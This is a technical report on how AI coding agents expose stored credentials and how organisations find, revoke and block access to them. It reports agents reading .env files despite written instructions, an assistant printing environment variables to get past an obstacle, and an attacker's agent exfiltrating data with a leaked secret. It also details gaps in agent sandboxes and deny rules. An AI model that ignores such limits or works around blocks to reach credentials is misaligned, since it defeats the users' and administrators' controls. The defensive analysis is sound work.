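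Hush found the credentials by first locating the fields where they are stored, then judging each value by its key name, length, entropy and characters. A general scanner that reads the same string in a transcript or log has only the string and a few words around it. Hush's method probably missed some secrets too, because weak passwords have low entropy. Hush treats its figures as lower bounds for a different reason, which is that GitHub's search leaves out some files. It didn't test any of the credentials by logging in with them.

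GitGuardian (2025) had earlier found that such generic secrets made up more than half of all the leaks it detected in 2024, which fits Hush's 55% fairly well. Both companies sell products for finding or replacing credentials, but they looked at different files with different methods.

Hush also checked up to seven previous versions of 7,681 files that contained credentials. In 243 of these files, about 3%, someone had removed a secret that was still in an older commit. A scan of only the current files would have missed all of the removed secrets, and Hush would have missed any that appeared only in versions older than the seven it checked.

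Secrets in agent skills are even harder for scanners to detect. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* notes that existing detectors look for a secret as a quoted value in program code. In a skill, the credential can be part of a plain English sentence, such as an instruction to log in as "admin" with a certain password. No pattern describes that sentence, and its entropy is ordinary, but an agent will understand it because it was written for the agent. The secrets that scanners miss are therefore not especially hard for an agent to find. An agent looking for a way past an obstacle, like the one at PocketOS, can use a password in a note as easily as a key in a standard format.

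### Estimating what two scanners miss

Apiiro ran Gitleaks and TruffleHog on its 1,122 settings files that contained secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and 215 were missed by both.

| | TruffleHog flagged | TruffleHog missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks flagged | 300 | 264 | 564 |
| Gitleaks missed | 343 | 215 | 558 |
| Total | 643 | 479 | 1,122 |

Gitleaks caught 50% of the files in Apiiro's count, TruffleHog 57%, and the two together 81%. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro's explanation that scanners look for a provider's prefix or a long random string. A password after `PGPASSWORD=`, `sshpass -p` or `mysql -p` is an ordinary word, so it has neither. In TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), a researcher at the security company Lakera similarly said that existing tools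 are good at finding known patterns in source code, but the credentials in these files are inside approved shell commands.

Apiiro sells secret detection and criticises scanners built on regular expressions in its marketing (*Secrets Security*), so it had a reason to publish a test on which the free tools do badly. The test files also favour Apiiro's argument because they consist largely of shell commands. Both tools would presumably do better on a folder of cloud keys.

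An organisation cleaning its own machines doesn't have a total like 1,122 to compare with. It can estimate one from the overlap between two scanners, in the way biologists count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries a mark. TruffleHog's 643 files are the second catch. Gitleaks had flagged 300 of them, or 46.7%. If Gitleaks flags 46.7% of all secret-bearing files, and it flagged 564, the total is 564 / 0.467. Written in one step:

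564 × 643 / 300 ≈ 1,209

The overlap between the two scanners gives an estimate of 1,209 files, 302 more than the 907 that at least one scanner flagged. Even without Apiiro's count, anyone running both tools could have told from the overlap that the tools had probably missed a quarter of the files. The estimate is within 8% of Apiiro's figure.

The total number of secrets can be estimated by multiplying the numbers that two scanners find and dividing by the number that both find. This assumes that whether Gitleaks flags a file makes no difference to the chance that TruffleHog flags it. That is usually doubtful, because both look for the same well-known formats and miss the same plain passwords, so a large overlap may only mean that they share a blind spot. Suppose a machine has 200 secrets, of which 100 have a vendor's format and 100 are typed passwords. Each scanner finds 90% of the first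 group and 10% of the second, or 100 secrets in total. If the scanners are independent within each group, both find 81 + 1 = 82 of the same secrets. The formula then gives 100 × 100 / 82 ≈ 122, when the true number is 200.

Apiiro's files can be used to check the assumption that the scanners are independent. If they were, and the true total were 1,122, they would both have flagged about 564 × 643 / 1,122 ≈ 323 files. They both flagged only 300, probably because their rules differ and each covers some services better. This smaller overlap makes the estimate a little high.

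The other possibility is that Apiiro missed some files. It classified the secrets by format and context, according to Menow's *Claude Code : ce clic pour gagner du temps*, and didn't test whether they worked. So 1,122 is a careful count with an unknown error. The close match between the two numbers is encouraging, but one result on one kind of file doesn't justify trusting the formula elsewhere. It is safer to treat such an estimate as a minimum, because shared blind spots lower it and are more common than the slight opposite effect seen here.

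Anyone who tries this has to remove the false alarms before counting, because they would inflate the estimate. Apiiro counted files, but a clean-up has to deal with each secret, and the 1,122 files held 1,379 different ones. A scanner that flags a file for its AWS key may still miss the database password two lines below it.

The totals depend even more on what is counted than on which scanner is used. Apiiro counted credentials that were still public in early November 2026. GitGuardian counted all those that developers had pushed to GitHub in the same kind of file since January 2025, including any later deleted, and found 31,088 different credentials, of which 5,343 worked when it detected them.

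### When a scan finds nothing

A scanner with recall r has a (1 − r)ᵏ chance of missing all of k secrets if its misses are independent. At the 81% recall that the two free tools reached together on Apiiro's files, a single secret has a 19% chance of being missed, and five secrets would all be missed only about once in 4,000 scans. But misses tend to go together. If all five are passwords that someone typed into commands, a scanner that misses one will probably miss the rest. The eight copies that GitGuardian found of each working secret also help less than eight independent chances would, since a string with no recognisable format has none in any of its copies.

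A clean result is therefore stronger evidence for some kinds of credentials than for others. If Gitleaks and TruffleHog have both read a project's files and full history and reported no AWS keys, there are very likely none in readable text there. But a clean result gives little assurance about database passwords, internal tokens or a login in a sentence of an agent's instructions, and none about files the scanner skipped. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know which folders and history the scan covered, which user account it ran under, and whether the tool hid findings it couldn't verify.

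GitGuardian found so many secrets on the developer machines it sampled that, if a first scan of a developer's laptop finds none, the scan has more likely failed than the laptop is free of secrets. The scanner may have been given the wrong path, lacked permissions or been set to show only verified findings. Planting a few test secrets before the scan would expose these problems.

The issuers' records provide a check that doesn't depend on what a secret looks like. Amazon lists the access keys for each user of an account, and GitHub lists a user's personal access tokens. If Amazon shows four active keys and the inventory includes only three, the fourth may be in a file that the scan missed, on another machine, or no longer stored anywhere. In any of these cases, somebody has to trace or revoke it.

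## Taking credentials out: replace, revoke, delete and clear the copies

Revoking a secret ends the exposure because the issuer stops accepting it, which disables every copy, including those that no scanner found. Deleting the file that a scanner flagged is quicker, but it removes only one copy. Any others, such as those in backups, old commits or transcripts on a model provider's servers, still work.

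GitGuardian scanned container registries that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. Within weeks, about 18% had gone offline or closed to outsiders, but in several cases the credentials from them still worked.

Deletion still matters because the program that used the old secret usually needs a new one, and an agent can read the new one just as easily if it goes into the same file. A full removal therefore starts with finding out who owns the secret and what uses it. Someone then stores a replacement in a better place, puts a reference to it in the file, tests the program and revokes the old secret. The last steps are deleting the file and clearing the other copies.

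### One laptop, four secrets

Suppose a developer at a company with a web shop scans her laptop and finds four secrets. The project's `.env` file contains the password of a shared development database and a live key for the company's payment provider. The project's MCP configuration file, `.mcp.json`, contains a GitHub token that lets her coding agent read issues and propose changes. `~/.aws/credentials` contains an access key she created two years ago.

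Whoever replaces or removes a secret first has to find out who else depends on it. The issuer's records can help. For example, AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys* explains how to look up which user an access key belongs to and when it was last used. If the owner isn't obvious, GitHub's *Organizing remediation efforts for leaked secrets* suggests assigning the remediation to the person who committed the secret or to the repository's administrator.

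She doesn't need a live payment key on the laptop because she only makes test purchases. Payment providers usually issue separate test keys that can't move money, so she puts one in the company's secrets manager. The shop's production server also uses the live key from the laptop, so customers couldn't pay if she revoked it now. The colleague who runs the server creates a new live key, installs it there, confirms that a payment goes through, and then revokes the old one.

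The database password is harder because PostgreSQL keeps one password per user. Changing it would cut off every program that still has the old one. She creates a second database user with the same permissions and stores its password in the secrets manager. Then she removes both secrets from `.env` and starts the shop through the manager's launcher, a small program that fetches secrets and passes them to whatever it starts. Bitwarden's *Your coding agent can read your .env file* gives an example for its own product:

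`bws run -- 'python my_script.py'`

The shop's code doesn't change, since it still reads `DATABASE_PASSWORD` from its environment. A colleague's script, which refills the database with sample data every Monday, also used the old database user, so she switches it to the new one. She then blocks the old user from logging in. PostgreSQL checks a password only when a program connects, so open connections would keep working, and she restarts the shop to close them. HashiCorp's *Remediate leaked secrets*, written for its secrets manager, Vault, similarly describes rotation as smooth only for programs that don't cache credentials.

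Once the Monday script has run without errors, she deletes the old database user. She moves the harmless settings left in `.env`, such as a port number, to an ordinary settings file, then deletes `.env`.

The MCP configuration file has to stay, because the agent needs it to find its tools. Before the clean-up it looks like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "github": {
      "command": "github-mcp-server",
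      "args": ["stdio"],
      "env": {
        "GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN": "ghp_the-actual-token"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Afterwards a reference takes the token's place:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "github": {
      "command": "github-mcp-server",
      "args": ["stdio"],
      "env": {
        "GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN": "${GITHUB_MCP_TOKEN}"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

When Claude Code loads the file, it replaces the reference with the value of the environment variable `GITHUB_MCP_TOKEN`. According to HostTracker, it does this in commands, arguments, environment entries, addresses and headers. HostTracker also notes that teams are meant to commit this file. The syntax accepts a fallback value, as in Anthropic's example `${API_KEY:-default-key}`, but a real key typed there would again be an embedded secret.

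She sets the variable to a new token that covers only the repositories the agent works on and expires after 30 days, and she tests it before revoking the old one. References to variables sometimes fail. In *Config interpolation ${env:NAME} not working in headers for remote MCP servers*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that the editor sent a remote server the text of the reference instead of the token, although the same syntax worked with local servers.

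After revoking the old token, she can check that it no longer works with a single harmless request. GitHub did this during its own clean-up by asking its API which user a token belonged to. Status 200 meant the token still worked, and 401 meant it was invalid or revoked. GitHub treated 403 and 429 as inconclusive because they can mean that the server has limited or blocked the request.

She can replace the AWS key with temporary credentials. AWS (2025) introduced the command `aws login`, which opens a browser for the user's normal sign-in and then supplies temporary credentials to local tools. Most current AWS tools can use them directly, and older ones can get them through the command-line program. The old key keeps working after she signs in, until someone deactivates it.

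AWS's record shows that the old key was last used at three that morning, while she was asleep. A backup script on one of the company's servers uses it, and a script can't sign in through a browser. If the server runs on AWS, the script can use a role, which supplies temporary credentials that renew automatically. Cristian Ilac, a manager on AWS's identity team, strongly recommends roles for programs that run on AWS. She moves the script to a role and deactivates the old key. A few weeks later, she deletes the key at AWS and removes it from the file.

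### What breaks when the order is wrong

AWS lets each user have two access keys so that the old and new keys can overlap. It also separates deactivating a key, which an administrator can undo, from deleting it, which is permanent. Tenable's *2.12 Ensure access keys are rotated every 90 days or less* sets out the same sequence as part of a widely used security benchmark. By that standard, the key in the example had missed eight rotations. Tenable advises deactivating the old key before deleting it, even if AWS shows no recent use. Any programs that still depend on the key then stop working, and someone can reactivate it while updating them.

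If the developer had deleted `.env` first, the shop would have failed to start. She would probably have restored the file or asked a colleague for the password in a chat message. An agent asked to repair the failure might have looked for another credential, as the assistant in NordLayer's incident did when it printed the environment variables. Revoking the credentials first would have stopped the shop's payments and the nightly backup.

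The most tempting mistake is to replace a secret without revoking the old one, because nothing breaks. The new secret works and the project is clean, but the old secret is still valid in every copy the scan missed, so the company now has two live credentials instead of one.

Advice on the order of these steps seems to conflict. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* makes revoking or rotating the secret the first step, while GitGuardian tells people who have exposed a secret to plan its rotation and not to revoke anything yet. HashiCorp says to rotate at once, but to put the new secret in the vault before changing the code. The right order depends mostly on who may already have the secret. If a stranger may have it, AWS recommends deactivating the key immediately, and this is usually worth doing even if it causes an outage. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub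 secrets faster than teams can revoke* reports an intrusion, described by Microsoft, in which an AI agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked secret and began extracting data five minutes after the search started.

Nothing suggests that an outsider has the secrets on the laptop, though, so it is reasonable to replace them before revoking the old ones, provided somebody sets a date for the revocation. A secret that an agent has already sent to a model provider falls between these two cases. Delaying its revocation by a day to avoid an outage seems fair, but a month seems too long.

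Revoking a credential also doesn't undo what someone did with it while it worked. An intruder with an administrator's key can create a second key, which keeps working after the first is revoked. So if an outsider may have used the credential, the owner also has to search the logs for new keys, accounts and permissions.

### When an environment variable is only another hiding place

Moving a secret from a file to an environment variable doesn't remove it, though developers often assume it does. If a developer sets `GITHUB_MCP_TOKEN` in her terminal and then starts Claude Code there, the agent inherits the token, and its commands can usually read it too. Setting the variable in `~/.zshrc`, which the terminal runs at startup, is worse, because the secret is then in plain text on the disk and in the environment of every program she starts from a terminal.

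A launcher such as `bws run` avoids the need for a plain text file. Companies that sell launchers disagree about how much protection that gives. Infisical's *Your AI Coding Agent Is Reading Your .env File* argues that an agent cannot directly access the variables of a running process, so injecting secrets at launch removes the agent's path to them "entirely". Bitwarden warns that any process running in a shell can read all the variables set there.

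They are describing different arrangements. Infisical assumes that the agent runs in one terminal and the developer launches the application in another, so the agent doesn't inherit the application's variables. Even then, "entirely" is too strong, because Linux normally lets a program read the starting variables of the same user's other processes. Coding agents also usually start the application themselves to test it. An agent that may run the launcher can use it to start any program with the secrets, including one that prints them.

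The launcher also needs its own login. In Bitwarden's example, this is an access token in an environment variable, which Bitwarden acknowledges an agent could expose. The token opens only the two secrets the script needs, the manager logs each fetch, and revoking the token cuts off access to both. This is safer than an `.env` file full of unrelated passwords. A keychain could hold the access token instead. It can prompt the developer to approve each release, but if she has told it to always trust the launcher, the agent can use the launcher without her noticing.

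Cloud sign-in also leaves credentials on the disk. According to AWS's *Login credentials provider*, `aws login` by default stores temporary credentials in `~/.aws/login/cache`, along with a refresh token for obtaining new ones. The credentials expire after 15 minutes, and the tools renew them for up to 12 hours before the user has to sign in again. A temporary credential that ends up in a transcript therefore stops working within 15 minutes, whereas the two-year-old key would have worked until someone revoked it.

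While the session lasts, though, an agent on the laptop can do whatever the session allows, which may be more than the old key allowed. The session gets its permissions from the identity the developer signs in with. The sample log entries that AWS published with the feature show a role called Admin. A developer who replaces a narrow key with an administrator's session gives the agent more access, but for a shorter time. She should sign in with a limited role before starting an agent.

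| Replacement | What remains on disk | What the agent can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Variable set in a shell profile | The secret, in plain text | The secret, in the file and in its own environment |
| Launcher starts the agent | Possibly the launcher's login | The secret, in its own environment |
| Launcher starts only the application | Possibly the launcher's login | Whatever the launcher fetches, if the agent may run it |
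| Cloud sign-in | Temporary credentials and a refresh token | The session's permissions, for up to 12 hours |

In the worked example, this affects the GitHub token most. If the developer starts Claude Code through the launcher, the reference in `.mcp.json` works, but the token is in the agent's environment. She can instead make the launcher the `command` in `.mcp.json`, so it starts the MCP server and passes the token only to that server. The launcher's login must then also be out of the agent's reach, or the agent can use it to fetch the token.

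If the agent is to run the shop's tests, the database password and the test payment key must stay within its reach. The developer can probably accept this, because those credentials now give access only to a development database and a payment system without real money. To keep even these from the agent, she would need a credential broker, a process outside the agent's environment that adds the credentials to the agent's requests.

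### Copies that outlast the file

Judging by GitGuardian's count, the laptop probably holds other copies of each secret, and there may be more on machines the developer doesn't control.

| Copy | What clears it | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Git history | Rewriting the history and cloning the repository again | Forks, pull requests and colleagues' clones |
| Container images | Rebuilding without the secret and deleting old versions | Images that other machines have already downloaded |
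| Backups and snapshots | Usually only their expiry | Everything, until then |
| Shell history | Deleting the line and closing open terminals | Copies in backups or on synchronised machines |
| Agent transcripts | Deleting the session files | The provider's copy, until its retention period ends |
| Editor and build caches | Clearing them and rebuilding | Build results already installed elsewhere |

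If one step of a container image build copies `.env` into the image and a later step deletes it, the file disappears from the finished file system but stays in the earlier layer. GitGuardian found secrets in 18% of the images it scanned in open registries, and 15% of those secrets worked. In a much larger scan of 15 million images, it found 100,000 working secrets, according to a summary in Security Boulevard's *Moltbot Personal Assistant Goes Viral*.

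The clean-up can create new copies of a secret. If the developer types the old password into a search command to find where else it occurs, her shell will probably save the command in its history. Moving `.env` to the desktop's trash leaves it readable in another folder. GitHub found secrets in support tickets, incident notes and wiki pages as well as in code, and it had to redact them before passing the reports on, because otherwise each new ticket would have contained another copy.

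### What rewriting Git history reaches

The laptop's `.env` was in `.gitignore`, so Git never stored it. But the team had committed `.mcp.json` with the GitHub token in it. A new commit that replaces the token with a reference leaves the token in the old commit. Hush found the same thing in about 3% of the MCP files it checked.

In the same Help Net Security article, GitGuardian describes a test that shows how little protection this gives. It planted nine credentials in the configuration files, commit history and side branches of a simulated GitHub repository. It then gave the repository to an agent built with ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI-run security testing. The agent had no secret scanner and worked with Git and ordinary text search. Some prompts told it to look for exposed secrets, and others only asked it to assess the repository's security.

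The agent found eight of the nine credentials in every run in which it investigated. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. One of the eight was an AWS key that a developer had supposedly deleted in the next commit.

The model declined to use the credentials, so the test measured only discovery. It also used an agent built for security testing, which has every reason to look for secrets. A coding agent fixing a bug would have less reason to read old commits, at least until it ran into an obstacle. Nine credentials in one repository are also too few to give a reliable discovery rate. Still, an ordinary coding agent has everything it would need to find the deleted key. Deleting a secret from the current version shouldn't count as removal if an agent can read the project's `.git` folder.

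To remove secrets from earlier commits, GitHub recommends git-filter-repo, which rewrites the history by either removing a named file or replacing each listed secret with other text. The developer then force-pushes the new history to GitHub, overwriting the old branches and tags. The tool removes a file only under the paths it is given, so a file that was once renamed needs a second entry. Text replacement skips binary files. It also reads the secrets from a text file, which the developer has to delete afterwards.

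Rewriting the Git history doesn't change other people's copies, so the old commits remain in colleagues' clones and in every fork. The commits can also still appear in GitHub's cached pages and pull requests, which a developer can't change herself. GitHub will help purge them only if it decides that rotating the credentials can't remove the risk. It probably won't help with a token that its owner can revoke in a minute, so the revoked token would stay visible in an old pull request.

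Rewriting the history also causes problems for everyone else on the project. The commit with the secret and every commit after it get new identifiers, which breaks tools that refer to the old ones. Commit signatures disappear, and open pull requests can lose their comments. If a colleague with an old clone pulls the new history and then pushes, the secret returns to the repository. GitHub warns that the rewrite can lead people to the secret, since anyone with an old clone can compare it with the new history and see what is missing.

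Protecting a disk from an agent requires much less than this. The agent reads the local clone, so after a rewrite the developer has to delete her old clone and make a new one. If nobody rewrites the history but the token has been revoked, the agent can still find the token but can't use it. GitHub's guide says revocation alone may be enough, and for most API keys and tokens that seems right. Rewriting is more worthwhile for material that revocation can't protect, such as customers' data or a private key that decrypts files other people already have.

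GitHub also advises against deleting an unused repository just because it once contained a secret. Investigators would need the repository's history as evidence if somebody had already misused the secret. GitHub generally revokes the secret, archives the repository and keeps the history.

### Why so many old secrets still work

GitGuardian retests secrets it found in public commits in earlier years. Of the secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. So about nine in ten of those that worked in January 2025 still worked a year later.

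GitGuardian also found that about 77% of the secrets leaked in 2025 still worked, compared with 70% of those from 2024, 66% from 2023 and 64% from 2022. If the groups are otherwise similar, most owners who revoke a secret do so within the first year or so, and few of the others ever do. Some of these owners must have known about the leak, because GitGuardian automatically emails the author of a commit when it finds a secret in it.

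The 64% figure covers only public leaks, so it doesn't measure how well companies manage the secrets on their own machines. Public GitHub contains many abandoned personal projects whose owners have little reason to act, and GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets have little impact. But a public leak is a very clear reason to revoke a secret, so companies are unlikely to act faster on credentials that are only stored on a laptop.

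GitGuardian attributes the delay to fear of outages. The same credential may be in build systems, several repositories and container images, and other teams or suppliers may use it too. An owner who can't list all those places risks causing a failure by revoking the credential, so leaving it active looks safer. The company also says in its press release that security teams often have no repeatable procedure for replacing a leaked secret.

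GitHub's own clean-up supports this explanation. It began with more than 20,000 alerts across more than 15,000 repositories. About 18,000 of the alerts came from five repositories and were for inactive secrets, many of them fakes for testing GitHub's scanner. GitHub closed those within days. The remaining 2,000 or so took most of nine months because GitHub had to find out whether each credential still worked and who could replace it, and some repositories had no clear owner.

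Handling only the secrets that a scanner can verify would shorten the list but miss important ones. GitGuardian calculates that 46% of the secrets it rates as critical have no automatic check.

GitHub eventually began measuring its engineering teams partly on their progress in dealing with secrets. It also started a separate effort to give every secret in its credential manager a lasting owner, so whoever has to replace one knows whom to ask.

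## The case for leaving the files in place and blocking the agent's reads

Removing credentials can take months, as it did at GitHub, but an administrator can set up a rule that forbids agents to read `~/.aws` and `~/.ssh` in an afternoon. Nobody has to move the keys to a new system, and people's own programs keep using them. If the rule causes trouble, the administrator can delete it.

Blocking the agent's reads would have saved the developer with four secrets on her laptop a lot of work, since nothing that depended on the old credentials would have had to change. Blocking also doesn't rely on a scanner recognising a secret, because a rule covers a file whatever is in it.

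Companies can push such a block to every machine at once. GitHub lets them enforce its sandbox policy through Microsoft Intune and similar services for managing employees' computers (GitHub, 2026). Anthropic offers templates for Intune, Jamf, Iru and Group Policy, and the resulting managed settings take priority over anything a user or project can set. Cursor's team policies also take priority over a user's own files, according to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*.

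In practice, though, a company needs a separate policy for each product, because Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot all use different formats for their rules. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* explains that even the Copilot app and Copilot CLI keep separate settings. The rules also apply only to the agents they were written for, so they don't stop malware.

How well a block works depends on what enforces it. The table runs from the weakest kind to the strongest.

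| Block | What enforces it | Reads it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction to the agent | Nothing outside the model | None reliably |
| The tool's own deny rules or ignore file | The agent's host program | The agent's file tools and, in some products, common shell commands |
| Operating-system sandbox | The operating system | Every process that starts inside the sandbox |
| Container or virtual machine | The boundary around it | Everything that runs inside, which can see only the mounted folders |

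### Written instructions

A developer can add a line to `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` telling the agent never to open `.env`. This is easy and works across products, but it relies on the model to comply. If the model issues a read call for the file anyway, the host program opens it. Anthropic explains that instructions affect what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

In April 2026 the software developer Martin Paul Eve wrote on eve.gd that a colleague using Claude through Cursor had specifically instructed it in `AGENTS.md` not to read the `.env` file. Claude read the file anyway, which sent the contents to the provider. Eve's account is second-hand and doesn't give the model's version. It covers one incident, so it can't show how often the same instruction would have worked.

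Cursor's defaults at the time help explain why nothing else stopped the read. In *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore*, a thread from spring 2026, Cursor's staff acknowledged that `.gitignore` and Cursor's default ignore list applied only to its search index, not to the agent's file-reading tool. By September, Cursor's *Ignore files* listed `.env` as ignored by default and stated that Cursor blocks its agent from ignored files. This suggests that Cursor has closed the gap. A developer who wants to be sure can still list `.env` in the project's `.cursorignore` file, as the staff recommended in the spring.

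A small experiment gives somewhat better evidence than Eve's single case. In *LLM Coding Agents Are Munching Your Secrets*, Roleke (2025) put realistic fake secrets in their usual places in six open-source projects, then ran coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on the projects in containers. A proxy logged every message the agents sent to the model providers, and Roleke counted a secret as leaked if it reached the provider.

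Roleke tried five prompts. When he asked for help setting a project up, every agent leaked at least one secret from every project on every run. They leaked fewer when he asked them to invent a task or add a small feature, and in one project Claude and GPT-5-nano leaked none. When he repeated the set-up request with an instruction not to leak any secrets, GPT-5 leaked somewhat fewer but Claude leaked more. His last prompt asked for a small feature and told the agents never to open `.env` or `.yml` configuration files. They still opened some, and he suspects that they lost track of the instruction partway through the task.

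The warning about leaks is a poor test of obedience because a model may not treat reading a file to set up a project as leaking it. The last prompt is a better test because it names the files. Six projects and five prompts are too few to estimate how often models obey. Roleke also has a commercial interest in the results, since he sells a gateway that filters secrets out of requests to AI providers. He used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which newer ones have replaced.

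Newer models may well follow such instructions more often, but the host program still doesn't enforce them, so a developer can't know whether the agent will follow them in the next session. Instructions are more useful alongside a block, because they can tell the agent what to do when a read fails. A line such as "use the test settings in `config.example`" might have given the assistant in NordLayer's incident somewhere better to look.

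### Deny rules and ignore files

A deny rule makes the host program refuse the agent's request to read a file. In Claude Code, the rule `Read(~/.aws/**)` stops the agent's file tools from opening anything in the `~/.aws` folder. Claude Code checks deny rules before rules that ask the user or allow an action, so a later permission can't override a denial.

Anthropic describes Claude Code's rules for blocking reads as a "best-effort attempt" to cover every built-in tool that reads files. The rules also apply to files that a user mentions in a prompt, text that a connected editor shares, and shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files, such as `cat` and `head`. They don't apply to other programs that open files themselves.

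Coverage also depends on the version. Claude Code has checked files that a command takes as redirected input since version 2.1.257, and pasted image paths since 2.1.290. Two machines with identical rules may therefore have different protection if one is behind on updates.

Claude Code's rules are easy to get wrong. An absolute path must start with two slashes, not one as it would almost everywhere else. `Read(/secrets/**)` in a user's personal settings therefore protects a folder inside `~/.claude`, not the project's `secrets` folder. A `.claudeignore` file has no effect, and Anthropic advises moving its entries into deny rules. A developer can catch most of these mistakes by putting a harmless file in the protected folder and asking the agent to open it.

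In Cursor, `.cursorignore` plays the same role. Cursor's own file tools obey it, but Cursor warns that terminal commands and MCP tools may still be able to read the files it lists. Cursor staff have said on the company's forum that terminal commands also obey it when they run in Cursor's sandbox. In *Documentation feedback*, a user who welcomes this behavior complains that the official documentation doesn't describe it. Security teams can't easily rely on a forum reply when they decide whether to approve a tool.

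Copilot has a similar feature called content exclusion, which lets administrators of a repository, organisation or enterprise list files that Copilot must not use. It requires a Business or Enterprise plan. In August 2026 GitHub did not support it in the Agent mode of Visual Studio Code and other editors. On 2 September, GitHub extended it to the Copilot app and CLI (*Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI*, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention the editors, so a company can't assume that one exclusion list now covers every way its developers use Copilot.

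### Sandboxes that cover every process

A rule on the file-reading tool checks the model's requests, while a sandbox checks what running programs do. If any program inside the sandbox tries to open a forbidden file, the operating system blocks it, regardless of the program's name or author.

Cursor's staff explain in *Clarification request* how Cursor blocks reads of ignored files. On Linux, Cursor covers each ignored file with one that nobody has permission to open. On macOS, Apple's Seatbelt system refuses the read, and the program gets the message "Operation not permitted". The block applies to Git and the build tool Maven as well as to `cat`.

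Sandboxes also leave some reads uncovered. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, doesn't run on native Windows, and covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's file tools, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) run outside it. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for staff and students, says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

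Anyone using Claude Code therefore needs both a deny rule and the sandbox. One entry can serve for both, though only in one direction. According to Anthropic, a path that a developer forbids in the sandbox's own settings is still open to the file-reading tool. But Claude Code adds the `Read` deny rules to the sandbox's configuration, so a path listed there is closed to the tool and to sandboxed commands alike. An administrator could send this to every machine:

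```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(.env)", "Read(~/.aws/**)", "Read(~/.ssh/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The last two settings keep Claude Code from running commands outside the sandbox. Normally, if a required component is missing, it runs them without a sandbox. With `failIfUnavailable` it refuses to start, which would also keep it from running on native Windows. The other setting stops Claude from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. By default, Codex and Copilot refuse to run a command when the operating system can't enforce a policy.

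Codex puts its deny rules in permission profiles, which were still in beta in July 2026. OpenAI's example rule, `"**/*.env" = "deny"`, covers environment files at any depth in the project. On Linux and Windows, Codex must find the matching files before the sandbox starts, and the administrator can limit how many folder levels it searches. The example limit is three, so a project with deeper folders needs a higher limit. The profiles apply to commands on the developer's machine, while MCP servers have their own controls.

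Cursor's sandbox applies `.cursorignore` to terminal commands only in folders that Git manages, according to *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*, a thread from July 2026. Cursor set this limit to keep the search for ignored files fast. A team that relies on the file therefore needs each project to be a Git repository.

When GitHub released Copilot's sandbox in June 2026, it isolated only shell commands. By November, Copilot CLI also ran MCP servers and language servers (which give editors information about code) inside the sandbox by default whenever it was on. Users still had to turn it on themselves unless their company required it.

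A sandbox blocks reads by every process inside it, so it protects against misuse of credentials as well as their disclosure. For example, `aws s3 ls` still works under a rule that only restricts the file-reading tool, but it fails in a sandbox that denies access to `~/.aws`.

Blocking reads in the sandbox also makes legitimate commands fail. If the sandbox denies `.env`, the developer can start her shop's app from her own terminal, but the agent can't start it to run the tests. Leaving the files in place therefore keeps local programs working when people start them, but for programs the agent starts, someone has to choose between a weaker block that lets them read their secrets and a stronger one that breaks them.

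GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* warns that if a user blocks `.env` before the file exists, Copilot CLI creates a folder with that name. A program that expects a file there will probably fail for reasons that are hard to guess.

Running the agent under a separate user account would give similar protection through ordinary file permissions, since the agent would no longer own the developer's files. One of Eve's colleagues suggested using file permissions, but Eve worried that this would complicate file access and severely restrict what the developer could do.

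### Mounting only chosen folders

A container or virtual machine has its own file system, and commands the agent runs there can read only the host folders that someone has mounted, or made available inside it. If the developer's `~/.ssh` isn't mounted, the agent can't read it, even without a rule to block it.

In May 2026, Anthropic described two approaches. Claude Code's sandbox leaves reads open by default and blocks network access. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran in a full virtual machine with access to only two folders on the user's computer, the one the user chose and `.claude`. Cowork keeps its credentials in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine.

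Anthropic explains the difference by who uses each product. Developers can read a shell command and judge whether it is dangerous, but many Cowork users can't and therefore need a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgment. That is a good reason to give office workers the stronger boundary, but it leaves developers with the looser limit on reads, and their machines tend to hold the most credentials. In Anthropic's exercise, the AWS file was exfiltrated through Claude Code.

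Anthropic has since moved the part of Cowork that runs the model's loop outside the virtual machine, because the whole product stopped working if the machine failed to start. The code that the agent executes still runs inside the machine, and Anthropic judges the effect on security to be minimal. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some had to connect to databases and other programs on the computer. These servers now run like any other installed software, and administrators decide which to allow. Mounts don't limit what these servers can read, so a company that relies on mounts has to review its MCP servers separately.

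Virtual machines also take longer to start than a sandbox, and a company's security software can't monitor what happens inside them. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs from Cowork afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Protection depends on who chooses the mounted folders. Cowork lets companies restrict users to approved folders and offers read-only mounts. Docker's sandboxes let a developer mount any folder unless the company sets a policy, according to Docker's *Organization filesystem access policies*. Even with a policy, the single rule `~/**` approves every developer's entire home directory, including all the credential files in it. After a policy change, a running sandbox keeps its old folders until it restarts.

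Claude Code users can get a similar boundary by running the whole program in a container or virtual machine, so that its file tools, MCP servers and shell commands all run inside it.

### Listing what is forbidden or what is allowed

People who favor removal object that a block has to list every path. Rules for `~/.aws`, `~/.ssh` and `.env` miss copies of the same secrets in shell history, build outputs and other agents' transcripts. Any new tool can store secrets in another location, and nobody can write a rule for that location until they know about it.

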